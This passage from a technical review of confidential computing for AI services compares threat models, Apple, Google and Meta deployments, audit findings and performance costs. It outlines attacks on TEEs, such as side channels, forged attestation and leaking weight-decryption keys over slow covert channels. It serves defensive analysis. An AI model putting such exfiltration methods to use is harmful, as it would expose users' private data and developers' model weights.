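A tenant with its own GPU and processor cores has the fewest means of attack. Song and colleagues used a shared memory controller to estimate answer lengths and detect some refusals, but not in confidential mode. Congestion on shared NVLink switches might also help a tenant recognise a neighbour's model. Nobody appears to have tried either attack on a GPU in confidential mode, and no published attack lets such a tenant read text, copy weights or change results.

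### The operator as an institution

Requiring two approvals doesn't help if the company orders both employees to approve. The company also controls the buildings, the network and the software updates, and a government may be able to compel it to use that control.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google, acting as a whole organisation, could always expose users' data. Google's central authorisation system decides which servers are genuine, so the company could make it approve a modified one. They consider some such power unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips could add a hidden way to copy data out. Cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it would avoid the problem, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead at 100 to 10,000 times, far too much for a chatbot.

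Dividing the roles between companies is a more practical remedy. If one runs the servers, another approves the software and others make the chips, a secret change requires either cooperation between them or a flaw in one of their products.

### Someone with physical access

An attacker with an interposer and control of the host can steal an Intel attestation key, run the service outside any TEE and read everything users send to it. HBM inside the GPU's package is harder to reach.

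Some confidential GPUs, however, use memory other than HBM. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential machines on Google Cloud with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, whose GDDR7 memory chips sit on the circuit board. It mentions encryption between the processor and the GPU but not encryption of the card's memory. If that memory holds plaintext, it would be an easier target than an H100's HBM.

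In the table below, "demonstrated" means researchers have carried out the attack on a TEE, though often without a GPU. "Plausible" means the attack has worked only on unprotected hardware, or a known signal or weakness should make it possible. "No evidence" means no published experiment supports it. The table omits availability because anyone who controls the host can stop the service.

| Attacker | Prompts and answers | Lengths and refusals | Model structure | Weights | Integrity |
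|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider or administrator who controls the host | Demonstrated, from the CVM | Lengths demonstrated; refusals plausible | Plausible | Demonstrated where the host can read ciphertext; no evidence for GPU memory | Demonstrated, through flaws since fixed |
| Another tenant with its own GPU | No evidence | Plausible | Plausible over shared NVLink | No evidence | No evidence |
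| Operator as an institution | Demonstrated | Lengths demonstrated; refusals plausible | Plausible | Plausible, through forged attestation | Demonstrated, through forged attestation |
| Person with physical access and control of the host | Demonstrated, through forged attestation | Demonstrated, since the text is exposed | Plausible | Plausible, through forged attestation; no evidence for HBM | Demonstrated, through forged attestation |

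### How deployed services fill the gaps

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that its devices can't handle themselves. It ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google Cloud, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). The Google Cloud version uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD SEV-SNP with Google's AI chips (TPUs), and Meta's service combines SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs.

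| Service | Hiding who sent a request | Opening the software to inspection | Controlling the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Anonymous authentication and relays | Apple promises to publish all binaries and give researchers access to live servers | Ledger of every machine; at least two independent roots of trust for critical parts |
| Google | Relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly; blinded tokens | Public ledger of software hashes; in 2025, auditors needed internal access to check further | Google's central authorisation system |
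| Meta | Relay run by Fastly; anonymous credentials | Ledger kept by Cloudflare; outsiders can't fully rebuild the software from source | Published list of authorised machines |

#### Making users hard to target

An administrator who wants to read one person's messages has to know which server will receive them. All three companies try to prevent this by separating a user's identity from the request. Google's version uses a *blind signature*, which lets a server sign a token without seeing it:

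1. The phone proves that it is a genuine device. It picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Google's issuing server m × rᵉ, where e is part of the server's public key.
2. The server checks that the phone hasn't requested too many tokens, then signs the disguised value with its private key d. The result is (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r, calculated modulo a public number N.
3. The phone divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen.
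4. The phone shows the signed token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which passes the encrypted request on to Google.

The relay receives the user's IP address but can't read the request. Google's server processes the request without receiving that address. Anderson and colleagues note that Google and the relay company could still identify users by working together, for example under a court order.

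This also makes side channels less useful. Suppose an attacker monitors one server out of 1,000 and requests go to servers at random. Each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching the monitored server, but someone who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance that at least one does. The attacker still wouldn't know who wrote that request, unless its text reveals the writer.

#### Inspecting the host as well

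Most confidential services treat the host as hostile and leave it uninspected. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop side channels. Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the software that researchers can inspect and devices can verify. This is the three companies' most direct defense against TDXRay, because the attack requires modified software on the host. An attacker would first have to defeat the checks on the host or find a flaw in the approved software.

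The hardware ledger addresses TEE.fail in a similar way, because a key stolen from an unlisted machine should be useless. An attacker should also have to forge evidence from two vendors, because there are two roots of trust. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026, so the earliest users may not have had all of them.

#### Guarding the sites

Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta keep its servers in locked enclosures with numbered seals and store each server's identifying keys only in temporary memory. Opening an enclosure would cut the power and erase the keys. They also advise against using AMD's VLEK, the signing key AMD issues to cloud companies, because an insider could extract it from one compromised processor that never appears on the public list. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines.

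Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute servers, as described in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The report covers a period that ended in April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

### What outside audits found

#### Google's service

Anderson and colleagues at the security company NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on Google's service, describe a timing attack that exploits how a phone connects. The connection takes four steps, and each one narrows the period in which the matching request can arrive. If only one person connects during that period, Google can tell who sent the request. Someone who regularly uploads large documents might also stand out over time. Google replied that the service has enough simultaneous users to hide these patterns.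 This defence is reasonable for typical users at busy times but weaker for people with unusual habits.

The auditors also found that an attacker could exhaust a server's memory by sending unlimited messages or oversized attestation data. A malicious app could use up a phone's certificate quota and lock the phone's owner out of the service. Neither attack requires control of the host, so an operator's ability to cut the power is no reason to dismiss them.

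Google doesn't pad requests or answers, so an observer can infer their lengths from the ciphertext. The auditors suggest padding for especially sensitive uses. Google said it was working on fixes for the memory problems, but the final version of the audit, from November 2025, still lists all 11 findings as "Reported". AMD's confidential computing platform was outside the audit's scope.

#### Meta's service

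In security audits of Meta's service, NCC Group listed 21 vulnerabilities and Trail of Bits listed 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings as high severity.

One of these flaws was that Meta's software switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's attestation. An engineer could have connected a fake device that recorded users' data and passed the work to a real GPU with confidential mode off. Another flaw let the host give the CVM false descriptions of its hardware at start-up. Hess and colleagues used this to write to the CVM's memory without changing its attestation. Meta has fixed both flaws.

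Two findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) are closer to the attacks that vendors exclude. One, rated low severity, is that Meta doesn't hide the size of answers. The other, rated informational, is that the tokenizer may leak information through the processor's cache. TDXRay later recovered most of the text of its test prompts this way, so the informational rating now looks too low. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. The eight it left open were all rated low or informational.

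Hess and colleagues did not test physical side channels or review NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, so their audit is not evidence about the GPU itself.

### Protecting model weights from theft

AI developers worry about protecting their models' weights as well as their users' prompts, since a thief could run a stolen model without paying to train it or keeping its safeguards. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security, from withstanding amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. It recommends confidential computing as one of several measures.

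A confidential accelerator probably helps most against mid-level attackers, meaning criminal groups and dishonest employees who would otherwise copy the weights from a machine they control. A capable state could also attack the hardware physically or pressure the operator.

#### Why slow channels threaten keys

The slowest covert channels are almost useless for copying a large model. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At the 20 bits per second that Song and colleagues achieved without errors, sending it would take

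8 × 10¹² ÷ 20 = 4 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 12,700 years. Even the NVLink channel, at 70 kilobits per second, would need more than three and a half years.

Even the slowest of these channels can carry a 256-bit key in seconds. Developers normally store weights in an encrypted file, possibly on the operator's disk, and the CVM receives the key after attestation. Someone who obtains the key can copy the file over an ordinary network, which takes about 13 minutes for a terabyte at 10 gigabits per second. The attacker would still need a program inside the CVM that can read the key and send it.

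Forged attestation is a more serious threat, because the attacker may not need a covert channel. If the developer's key server accepts any valid report from an Intel processor, it will send the key to the attacker. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to processors on an approved list. They can also keep keys away from the software that handles users' input. Apple does this on Google Cloud by holding attested keys in a separate CVM with no external inputs.

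Limits on outgoing traffic protect the weights if an attacker gets inside the CVM. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte takes about 93 days, which gives the developer time to notice. No TEE can stop a customer from collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them.

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Operators are more likely to use confidential mode if it doesn't slow their services much. Asad and Grunseid compared the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing low overhead, but they also published unfavourable results.

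| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard version of the serving software SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, corrected software | Usually under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Training on eight GPUs, with 16-bit numbers | 10% to 13% |

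The large loss on one GPU occurs mainly because the GPU sits idle while the serving software copies each finished token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but confidential mode makes the software wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate thread solves most of the problem, but this change was not yet standard in June 2026.

Launching a GPU program also takes about 12 microseconds longer. The serving software vLLM made about 185 launches per generation step in one test, which adds

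185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of launches as a *CUDA graph* and starting it with one command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes most of the remaining loss, and better software can't remove that loss.

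Some of these improvements should also reduce leaks. A CUDA graph gives the host fewer launches to time. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping the weights and key-value cache on the GPU because the encrypted link is slow. Doing so also removes the swapping traffic that a host could count.

The 1% to 3% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured is for the protection that NVIDIA and Intel offer. It doesn't include an oblivious tokenizer, padded messages or fixed schedules, so a customer who also wants to close the excluded channels will have more overhead.

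### Worthwhile protection or false assurance?

Trail of Bits supports using TEEs for private AI if developers pay close attention to the details. It considers the underlying idea sound and attributes the problems in Meta's service to gaps in implementation and deployment. The low overhead strengthens the case for TEEs. Many companies seem to agree. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% already used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it, although adoption is weak evidence of security.

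Critics object that customers must trust parts of a TEE they can't check. Wang and Oswald write that a TEE's security depends on trusting the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) similarly says that outsiders can't independently verify firmware in Google's confidential machines with H100 GPUs.

Companies can also promise more than their hardware vendors do. Meta says in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody outside a conversation can access its messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". But AMD's threat model for the processors in that service excludes cache probing and attacks on the memory bus of a running machine.

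Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on what the customer would do without it. A hospital that already sends records to an ordinary cloud server gains a great deal from confidential mode, even with all its exclusions. A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary takes on a new risk, because the messages would otherwise stay end-to-end encrypted. A promise that sounds absolute makes that risk easy to overlook.
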